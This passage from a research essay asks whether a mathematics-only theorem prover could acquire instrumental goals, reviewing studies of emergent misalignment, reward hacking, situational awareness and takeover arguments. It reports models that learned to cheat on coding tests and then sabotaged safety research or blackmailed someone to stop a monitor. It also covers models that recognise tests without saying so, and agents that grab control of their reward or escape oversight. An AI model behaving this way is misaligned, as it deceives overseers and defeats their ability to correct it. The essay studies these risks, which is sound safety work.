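A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the harmful action half the time, because the researchers presented the two options in both orders. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the stories made the model less sensitive to the difference between the actions rather than more inclined to cause harm. The fall to 9% is much more convincing, since guessing couldn't produce it.

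The favourable stories still had an effect after the models were trained on conversations and on people's preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose harmful actions 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on favourable stories. But the model trained on stories of harmful AI now also chose harmful actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

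OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same stories on a more capable model, similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens of favourable stories, another on the same amount of unfavourable ones and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason by rewarding them on tasks such as mathematics and coding. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In realistic conversations and in tasks where the model used tools, the favourable stories had no consistent advantage over the unfavourable ones. On the conversation tests, both copies trained on stories did at least as well as the copy without them. OpenAI suggests that the stories may have mattered mainly by making the subject more prominent, whether they were favourable or unfavourable.

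The stories therefore had their clearest effect on how a model answers questions about similar situations. There is much less evidence that the stories change what a capable model does when carrying out tasks.

### Reciting a rule and breaking it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) set up a conflict between what a model learned from documents and what it learned from examples. The model acted as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter with rules for sharing out the work, and another described dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. The model then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which both approaches gave the same answer.

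In later tests on cases where the approaches disagreed, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, its knowledge and endorsement of the charter stayed about the same.

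The documents also had less influence when the model learned the task from rewards. Sometimes the model quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Training documents seem to affect behaviour most when later training doesn't settle how the model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first trained on different descriptions of their intended character.

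The form of the text also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with prompts instead of training. The researchers gave models eight pieces of harmful financial or sports advice, then asked unrelated questions. When the prompt presented the advice as the model's earlier answers, about a third of the new answers were misaligned (harmful in ways developers try to prevent), compared with about 1% when the prompt presented the same advice as documents.

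### When a bad habit spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered it by accident and explained it only loosely, as a "malicious persona" that the model had picked up. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that later researchers produced the same effect with medical, financial and extreme-sports data.

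These models learned from examples of bad behaviour, not descriptions of it. But the spread to other subjects seems to depend on a character the model already had available. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found such a persona in a model before the harmful training began.

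Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of emergent misalignment in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single pattern in a well-behaved model raised its misalignment rate to as much as 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to such patterns, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

It is unclear how lasting the effect is. The 2025 study of personas found that a small amount of harmless training data could reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a quick recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. After removing that difference, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the usual measure, a single rate of misaligned answers, depends on the choice of questions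 and judge, and can make a loss of ability look like a change in behaviour.

### Rewarded cheating

Rewards can start the same kind of spread. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic rewarded models for coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat, and they also began to misbehave in ways that went well beyond coding, such as sabotaging safety research. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that changing one line of the instructions to present the cheating as acceptable reduced misalignment by 75–90%, although the models still cheated more than 99% of the time. The reward was the same in both cases, so the spread must have depended partly on the associations with cheating that the models had learned from human text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) notes that standard safety training made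 the models behave well in conversation, but not in tasks where they acted on their own.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so a correct program would fail and a cheating one would pass. The models that learned to cheat became more willing to do things like blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, while models trained on a version without the loopholes did not. A prompt that presented cheating as acceptable again prevented the cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour, although an earlier replication by the UK AI Security Institute had found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

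Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same protection from documents. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as useful because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model came to defend this view, even in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't trained on the documents.

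Documents worked better when they linked cheating to something new. After a model trained on text about cheaters who judge actions only by their results, learning to cheat made it give more answers that judged actions this way. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, at least at this scale. They tested only one model and one set of tasks.

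In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding models for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations also led to improvements in other areas.

### Do models come to want high scores?

Developers can reward cheating by accident. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents supposed to repair faulty software. Some instead downloaded a version that other people had already repaired, which passed the tests and earned the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that if a model had learned some cheating before it began to train on rewards, the rewards could greatly increase the cheating and spread it to new kinds of task.

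According to the summary published with his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano argues more broadly that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano helped invent the method of training on human feedback used for ChatGPT. One of his examples is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks the incident followed much the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles or aim for full control.

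Cohen (2026) gives the theoretical version of this argument in *The loss of control of AI*. An agent that maximises its long-term reward has an incentive to take complete control of that reward, which means stopping people from interfering.

Cheating alone doesn't show that a model wants a high score, because rewards can strengthen a habit without creating a desire for reward. The blackmail in Jose and Stastny's tests earned no points on the coding problems, so it looks more like villainy than points-seeking, although a model that wanted points might also object to monitoring. Conversation is a poor way to find out whether a model wants reward. Baines and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model deliberately trained to seek reward took destructive actions to get it but looked normal in conversation.

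### Testing for instrumental goals

If training for success creates instrumental goals, they should become more common as training continues. InstrumentalEval, a test by He and colleagues (2025), can help check this. Its 76 tasks cover behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted actions. A second language model judges whether each answer shows instrumental reasoning.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the test to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its later training. In that training, the model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally from rewards for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding.

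| Point in training | Answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After example answers | 25% |
| After preferences | 38% |
| Step 200 of reward training | 46% |
| Step 800 of reward training | 22% |
| Final version | 12% |

In a task-by-task comparison of the first and last rows, 13 tasks produced instrumental reasoning only in the earlier version and 3 only in the final one. The rate also fell in a larger version of the model, from 36% to 22%. Reward training therefore didn't steadily increase instrumental reasoning, and it may have reduced it.

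The peak at step 200 is doubtful. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers there, about the rate expected by chance when the first judge flags nearly half of them. The judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers, so the low rate at the end is more reliable. But the researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens. Reward training often makes a model's reasoning longer, so some later answers may have been cut off before they reached anything to flag. The test also measures what a model writes about a situation, and the model might act differently with real tools.

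### A system without characters

All the language models in these experiments learned from large amounts of human text. The documents about Claude could affect a model that had some idea of what Claude was, and the stories about AI assistants could affect a model that could answer as one. A mathematics-only system has no such role to adopt, and its training data has none of the stories about villains that Vetter and colleagues found. If emergent misalignment depends on those characters, training the system on false proofs might make it worse at proving theorems, but we would have no reason to expect it to start seeking power.

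However, a habit may not always need human characters to spread. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which each task had a standard kind of answer and an alternative kind that stood for misalignment. The researchers taught a model the standard answers, then switched it to the alternative on one task, and the switch spread to other areas. For an easy task, the amount of exposure to alternative answers early in training made little difference. For a harder task, more early exposure raised the ratio of the spread to the change on the task itself from about 0.20 to 0.37. A prover could perhaps learn a similarly general switch, for instance between proving a statement and exploiting a fault in the checker. This bad habit would carry over from one area of mathematics to another, but it would be very different from a desire for power.

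The results about rewards carry over more easily, because a system doesn't have to understand a reward to learn from it. If a faulty checker accepted every proof that contained a particular string of symbols, a prover could learn to print that string without training on any text about cheating or using the majority theorem.

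## How would a system get from a theorem about any agent to a plan for itself?

A prover that learns to exploit a faulty checker doesn't have to reason about itself. A system that used the majority theorem to make a plan would have to, because the theorem is about every decision-maker of a certain kind and the plan is for one in particular. Its reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. Suppose one action leads to a copy of all the options that another action leads to, plus some extra ones. Under certain conditions, the first action is then best for most goals.
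2. My situation is like this. Letting this computation end leads to few options, and keeping it going leads to more.
3. I choose in the way the theorem requires, and my goal isn't one of the exceptions.

It follows that keeping the computation going is the better choice for me.

The first part of the third premise, choosing in the required way, means following an optimal policy in the original theorem or being retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's version. The second part, about the system's own goal, is needed because "most goals" allows exceptions. A system that knows its goal could check whether that goal is an exception, but it could also skip the theorem and work out directly what serves the goal, as the chess robot does. The theorem would be more useful to a system that is unsure of its goal or expects someone to change it.

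Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't count goals, so they depend less on the third premise. They depend more on the second, because the system has to know of a reachable region where a plan would return at least the resources it uses.

Only the first premise is mathematics. The other two are contingent, meaning they could have been false, and no contingent fact follows from the axioms. Suppose a system could prove from the axioms that the machine it runs on has an off switch. The same proof would be valid if the engineers had left the switch out. Valid steps would then lead from true axioms to a false conclusion, which is impossible.

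Logicians have a more formal version of this argument. Suppose the system adds a name for itself, m, to its language, but no axioms about m. Any proof that uses m still works if a new variable replaces m throughout, so whatever the system can prove about m, it can prove about everything. For example, if it could prove that m has an off switch, it could prove that everything has one, including numbers.

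The system can still prove any number of "if" statements, such as "if m is in a process of this kind, then …". It might also find evidence that makes the second premise probable without proving it. That depends on what evidence a mathematics-only system could have about its own situation.

### Knowing everything except who you are

Knowing facts about the world is not enough to produce a plan for oneself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. When Perry realised that he was the shopper, he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own trolley. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behaviour changed because of a new belief, which he could express only with the word "I".

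Replacing "I" with a name can change what a belief leads someone to do. Believing that John Perry is making a mess would lead Perry to look in his own trolley only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs". Two lost campers could agree about every sentence in their guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

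People can also know all the same relevant facts and act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells another of Perry's examples, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers. Both know who is being attacked, but the victim curls up into a ball while the other hiker runs for help.

*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) describes a purer case. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and neither can find out by learning another fact about the world, because he already knows them all.

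Lewis treats learning a fact as narrowing down which possible world one lives in. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so on his account learning one rules out none of them. The gods in his example know which world they are in but not where they are in it, while a system that knew every theorem and nothing else would know neither.

Lewis also discusses Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, a man with amnesia who is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself. He can't work out who he is from the books alone. But he can also see his surroundings, and "I am seeing this" is already a belief about himself. If he reads that Lingens is the only person in the world in a place that looks like this, he can conclude that he is Lingens. A mathematics-only system may have a similar starting point, since it has a particular statement to prove now. But it has no equivalent of the library,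 because none of its training data describes provers, computers or the people who use them.

Philosophers dispute how special these beliefs are. On one view, the puzzles they raise are ordinary cases of failing to realise that two names refer to the same thing, like "the morning star" and "the evening star". Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that puzzles about oneself "cannot be resolved by objective information alone". Ruth Millikan made a different objection in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), that action doesn't generally depend on such thoughts. Perry maintained in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) that some indexicals are essential in the sense he had meant.

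A thermostat illustrates Millikan's point. It controls the temperature of its own room without representing which room that is, because it is wired to that room's heater. A trained habit can likewise guide a system's actions without representing which system it belongs to, but a theorem in a library is not connected to any particular system's actions.

### A program that has its own text

Mathematics has a kind of self-reference that needs no evidence at all. It is easiest to see in an instruction that reproduces itself:

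Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, his recursion theorem. Let g be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some data y. There is then a program e that treats its own text as the first input:

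e(y) = g(e, y)

To construct e, let s(x, z) be the text of program x with its first input fixed at z. Let r be a program that takes x and y and calculates g(s(x, x), y), and let e be s(r, r). Running e on y means running r on r and y, so

e(y) = r(r, y) = g(s(r, r), y) = g(e, y)

If g measures the length of its first input, for example, e reports its own length.

A program of this kind could find out something relevant to the third premise, because how a program with a given text chooses between outputs is a mathematical question, and the program may be able to prove the answer. But if one computer in Oslo and another in Lima both run e, both copies get the same text, and neither can use it to tell which copy it is. They are in much the same position as Lewis's gods. The program might also prove that it will stop after exactly a billion steps, but that proof is about an ideal machine that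 never loses power, so it can't establish whether someone will pull the plug after a million steps.

Kleene's theorem also doesn't show that training would produce such a program. A neural network doesn't automatically have access to the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### How information could get in

A mathematics-only system still runs on a physical machine, and its users may reveal more than they intend, first through the problems they choose. If they pick each problem from a million equally likely ones, each choice carries about 20 bits of information, and a thousand choices carry about 20,000. The choices also follow patterns. Human mathematicians write far more about three-dimensional spaces than eleven-dimensional ones, partly because they live in three dimensions. A system could infer this about its users, but it might conclude only that three-dimensional spaces are mathematically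 interesting, since they are that too.

Limits on time and memory are more relevant to the second premise. If every long attempt ends after 65,536 steps, the system can learn that attempts end, and it might guess from the number (2¹⁶) that it runs on a binary machine. If some attempts end at irregular times, something outside the calculation must be ending them. The system still wouldn't know what was ending them, or whether any output could prevent it from doing so.

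Feedback is probably the most informative, because it lets the system experiment. If the checker rejects a valid proof, the system has evidence that the checker is a physical program with faults or limits. If the choice of the next problem depends on the last answer, the system can learn which outputs lead to which inputs. It would then have a small decision process of its own, with states and actions it discovered by trial and error.

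The system's own code could reveal facts about its makers, especially if they left comments, file names or error messages in it. A speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* warns that a system might deduce "an awful lot" this way. Engineers can remove the comments, but the code would still show something about the hardware it was written for.

### Three frames of a falling apple

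Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote that dialogue, had already imagined how much a clever reader could infer from very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, people far more intelligent than us see the stars flash in a coded pattern. They decode it into pictures of another world and deduce that world's physics. They live in a simulation run by slower, less intelligent beings, and they eventually trick those beings and escape. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

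Yudkowsky says only that the superintelligence would have general relativity among its hypotheses, not that it could confirm it. Three heights at three times are just enough to fix the apple's starting height, its starting speed and a constant acceleration, leaving no data to test the result. For a falling apple, general relativity and Newton's theory also differ by less than one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect.

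A system that was very good at geometry could plausibly write down the equations of general relativity without observing gravity, although it wouldn't know that they described anything. It might work out many possible worlds before it received any evidence, and it would then need little evidence to choose among them. A hundred bits are enough to pick one out of about 10³⁰ hypotheses.

However, a system can learn a fact only from bits that depend on that fact. A webcam's pictures change when the apple moves, but the statement of a problem in number theory is the same whether or not the computer has an off switch, so no amount of thought about the statement will reveal whether it has one. The choice of problem might be slight evidence, but only if people whose computers have off switches choose differently from people whose computers don't. The characters in the story also had a lot of help,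 since they already knew about stars, pictures and messages, and had reasons to care who was sending the messages.

### Agents inside a prior

Another argument suggests that reasoning about users could come from mathematics itself. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a general method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far. It gives each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

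weight of p = 2^(−length of p)

The method predicts whatever the programs with the most combined weight produce next. This way of assigning weights is the universal prior.

In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano argued that agents inside some of these programs might manipulate the predictions. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in a few of these universes. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then write a message, in some easily specified part of their universe, that matches the user's data up to an important moment and then changes to a prediction that serves them.

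The program "simulate this universe and read that place" would then be a candidate explanation of the user's data. The true explanation may be long, because it has to describe both the user's universe and where the data appear in it. If the true explanation needed 500 bits and the manipulative program needed 480, the manipulative program would get 2²⁰, or about a million, times the weight.

This matters for a mathematics-only system because the definition of the universal prior uses no facts about the world. The system could use the prior to guess at its own situation. It might conclude that, among the programs that would output problems like the ones it is given, most of the weight belongs to those containing evolved beings who build provers and can switch them off. That would supply the second premise, at least as a probability, from almost no data.

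There are several good objections. No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, and a real approximation could not run a simulated universe long enough for anyone to evolve. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so an advantage of twenty bits in one language may disappear in another. For mathematical data, a much shorter competing program usually exists. For example, a program that just calculates the digits of pi predicts them perfectly and contains no beings, though it doesn't help explain why someone asked for pi.

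Even an exact calculation would show only how much weight the prior gives each program. The axioms don't imply that anyone should believe programs in proportion to that weight. Someone who does so assumes that the world is probably simple. That assumption may well be reasonable, but it is contingent, so the choice of prior has supplied the missing premise. The argument raises a serious worry about idealised predictors, but it gives only weak reason to expect a real prover to discover its users.

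### The agent outside its world

The best-known idealised agent that uses this prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every environment program that fits what has happened so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

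No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, and all of AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so none of them can contain AIXI. It could learn that a falling anvil will crush a certain computer, but not that it would then stop choosing actions, because in every hypothesis the exchange of actions and observations continues. Its only reason to protect that computer is that damage to it might lower the rewards AIXI expects.

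The theorems about power also treat the agent as separate from its world, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge of their own model. Turner and colleagues' agent always knows which state it is in, so it never has to discover that the second premise applies to it. This simplification is harmless in a theorem about which actions are optimal, but it omits the step that would be hardest for a mathematics-only system.

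Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the problem of describing agents that are part of the world they act on "embedded agency". An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. It is made of the same material as everything else, so an anvil can destroy it. If it has a model of the world, it also has to work out which process in the model is making its present decision. An embedded agent therefore has more to work out than AIXI does, but once it finds itself in its model, it has a clearer reason to protect its hardware.

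A mathematics-only system could also study embedded agents. This would give it another general theory, perhaps with a theorem about how such agents locate themselves in their models, but it would still have no model of the actual world to apply the theorem to.

### Can language models tell where they are?

Researchers have tried to measure self-location in language models, usually as part of "situational awareness". In 2023, *Taken out of context* defined a model as situationally aware if it knows in detail how models like it are developed, can recognise which stage of development it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. Without that last kind of knowledge, a fact about oneself can go unused. If Brad Pitt had amnesia, he might read that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine and not take it unless he suspected that he was Brad Pitt.

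In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests seven parts of this ability. In one part, a model has to say whether a short text comes from a test or from real use. Most leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did no better than guessing. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 longer transcripts and got much better results. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the cues that revealed tests included technical terms used in testing, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversation.

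*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and 746 transcripts. Its score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors. But the researchers asked each model directly, so the results don't show that a model would make this distinction unprompted.

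A model can recognize tests much more often than it mentions them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A model that doesn't mention a test may therefore still have noticed it.

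Donnelly and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles the three-premise inference. They trained a model on 164,470 invented documents about the "X100" family of AI models, which add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it on edited examples so that it would add the symbol without discussing tests in its reasoning. Finally, they varied what the prompt told the model about itself. The table shows how often it added the symbol.

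| Material | No information | "You are an X100" | "You are an X100" and "this is a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Harmful multi-step tasks (AgentHarm) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

With harmful requests, the model rarely used the rule unless the prompt also included the fact that this was a test. It didn't need that fact for exam questions, but the edited examples had already shown it adding the symbol to answers in tests. It may therefore have learned a habit rather than reasoned from "X100 models do this" and "I am an X100". Supplying both facts isn't always enough either, as the last column of the AgentHarm row shows.

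Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, are more sceptical about situational awareness. They reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and judged it "weakly implausible" that models have it. The study with the strongest methods found evidence against it, and the two studies that found evidence for it couldn't separate self-knowledge from memorised text. More generous scoring could change the rating to "weakly plausible". The later results show that models have become better at recognising tests, but they don't remove the problem of memorised text. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a March 2026 report from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a web-research benchmark because its questions were extremely specific and combined many conditions. A model could have learned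 from text about benchmarks that such questions usually indicate a test.

These figures therefore can't serve as estimates for a mathematics-only system. Language models train on papers, code and discussions about language models, and developers often reward them for accurate statements about themselves. The models therefore come to a test with something like Lingens's library, including the categories "test" and "real use". A mathematics-only system has none of this, and it might score no better than chance on a question about testing because it couldn't understand the question.

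Sensitivity to format is more likely to carry over. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked small language models to tell tests from real use, for example school mathematics problems from real conversations. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons were about formatting or artificial-looking details. In models of about 12 billion parameters, around 60% were, and about 35% were about the purpose of the prompt or memories of particular benchmarks. Stated reasons can be misleading, but the researchers also measured which words affected the answer. Just 5% of the words or word-parts accounted for about 70% of the effect in the smaller of two related models and 45% in the larger one.

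A prover could learn to tell problems apart by their format without any human text. Suppose its operators write test problems with short variable names and take research problems from a library that uses long ones. The prover might treat the two groups differently because different methods worked on each, and the test results would then mislead its operators. This could happen even if the prover did not know that one group was a test or that it had operators.

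## Do theorem provers already pursue instrumental subgoals?

Theorem provers already pursue instrumental subgoals within mathematics. They try to prove one statement because it would help prove another, and they drop it when it stops helping. A prover can do this even if it has no information about its operators or hardware, because it can still act on statements and the steps that might prove them. Whether these subgoals can ever include anything outside mathematics is a harder question.

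### Proof search as a decision process

De Moura compared proving a theorem in Lean to playing a game. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) call each move in such a game a tactic and each position a proof state, which includes the open goals and known facts. For example, suppose the goal is to show that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. One tactic might replace this goal with two easier ones, divisibility by 2 and by 3.

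This is a Markov decision process in which the states are lists of open goals and the actions are tactics. The reward is usually 1 for a complete proof and 0 otherwise, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) explains. A discount rate below 1 favours shorter proofs. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps from a complete proof is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a state six steps away is worth about 0.53.

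Designers can also penalize effort directly. The prover in *Reap* (2026) estimates how much more searching each state will need and prioritizes the states with the lowest estimates.

Not every prover works this way. *FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provers that search step by step, which fit the model well, from those that write a whole proof in one go. It puts DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in the second group. Such a prover may still plan its proof around subgoals, but it does so in the text it writes, and Lean checks only the finished proof.

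### What makes a lemma worth proving

A lemma is a statement that someone proves mainly in order to prove something else, which makes it an instrumental goal almost by definition. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, give an exact rule for deciding which lemmas to work on. In simplified form, it is:

cost of a plan = the sum of the costs of its lemmas

cost of a goal = the cost of its cheapest plan

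For example, suppose a theorem has two possible proofs. Plan A needs two lemmas, estimated to cost 30 and 40 cents of computation. Plan B needs one lemma, estimated at 50 cents. The search starts on plan B because it is cheaper. If the estimate for plan B's lemma rises to 90 cents, the search switches to plan A. If one of plan A's lemmas turns out to be false, its cost becomes infinite and the search abandons that plan. A lemma has no value of its own in this scheme, since the search works on it only as part of the cheapest plan for proving the theorem.

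A language model makes the first estimate of each cost, and the search corrects it from experience. If the model predicts 4 cents for a goal and an attempt costs 16, the new estimate is 8 cents, provided the search gives the prediction the same weight as one attempt. (It averages the logarithms of the costs, so one expensive attempt doesn't dominate.)

Jain and colleagues tested their prover on 80 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. They chose problems that were hard but within reach of current systems. With a limit of $3 per problem, the prover solved 96.3% of them at an average cost of $0.95. A strong agent that used the same language model in one long conversation solved 80.0% at an average cost of $1.44. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to splitting the work into shorter conversations, so the figures don't show how much the rule for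 choosing lemmas contributed.

Users can also ask this prover for short proofs, or for proofs that stay close to the subject of the theorem. One lemma in the tests was that a certain triangle has an area of 1/2. The prover could slice the triangle and integrate, or cut a unit square in half. By Jain and colleagues' measure, the integration proof refers to 25 results from outside the subject and the unit square proof refers to 6. A lemma about integrals is therefore useful when the objective is a short proof, but a drawback when the objective is to stay close to the subject. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, the search is retargetable over proofs of the same statement as well as over different statements.

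### Provers that split their own problems

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, combines a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, the chess program. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), one part of its network suggests tactics to try, and another estimates how difficult the current state is. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a later prover with a similar design.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof trained by proving or disproving millions of statements, and that each proof it found strengthened its language model. At the 2024 Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems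 into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. The only use of these variations was to make the system better at the original problem. This looks like the self-improvement on Omohundro's list, but AlphaProof practiced because its engineers had built the practice into its procedure, not because it had worked out that practice would help.

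More recent systems do more of the planning themselves. Jain and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V2 among the provers that turn an informal argument into a formal outline and then prove its subgoals separately. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also builds its proofs around lemmas.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) gives a good example of such planning. It describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini language models, that could use AlphaProof to prove lemmas. One of the agent's problems was a question Erdős asked about two sets of whole numbers, those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. He asked whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far you count.

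The agent guessed that they don't and divided the proof into four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three of them. The agent decided the fourth was too large and split it further. One new lemma was that some powers of 3 are very close to powers of 4, and another concerned the gaps between the results at those sizes. AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the agent on 353 open Erdős problems. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopaedia of number sequences. A simpler agent without AlphaProof later solved the same nine problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof by itself solved none of the nine.

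### A stronger statement can be easier to prove

Mathematicians sometimes prove more than they need because it is easier. Consider the sums of the first few odd numbers:

1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16

Suppose a prover has to show that such a sum is always a perfect square. The natural method is induction, proving the claim for n = 1 and then showing that whenever it holds for n, it also holds for n + 1.

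The second part fails here. The prover may assume that the first n odd numbers add up to k² for some whole number k. The next odd number is 2n + 1, so the prover has to show that k² + 2n + 1 is also a perfect square. But the assumption doesn't specify k. It allows n = 3 and k = 5, for example, and 25 + 7 = 32 is not a perfect square.

The proof works if the prover aims for the stronger claim that the sum is exactly n². The assumption then gives n² for the first n odd numbers, and adding the next one gives

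n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)²

The stronger claim immediately implies the original one, because n² is a perfect square. It takes more effort to find, because the prover must identify 1, 4, 9 and 16 as the squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order. But assuming it makes the induction step easier.

The formula also helps with other targets, such as proving that doubling n multiplies the sum by four, or that the first thousand odd numbers add up to a million. Neither result follows directly from the weaker claim that the sum is some perfect square. The prover can use the stronger claim to do anything it could do with the weaker one, after at most one extra step. Choosing the stronger claim therefore keeps options open, much like turning towards the square with both the cinema and the library.

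The formula is more useful than the other claim only when the prover's effort is limited. Both claims follow from the axioms, so a prover with unlimited time could reach the same theorems from either, but more of those theorems are within a few steps of the formula.

A prover can also strengthen a claim too much, since the best claim is strong enough to help but still true. For example, it would be even more informative if the sum were always the square of an odd number. But this is false, because the first two odd numbers add up to 4, which is the square of 2.

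### POWER inside a proof

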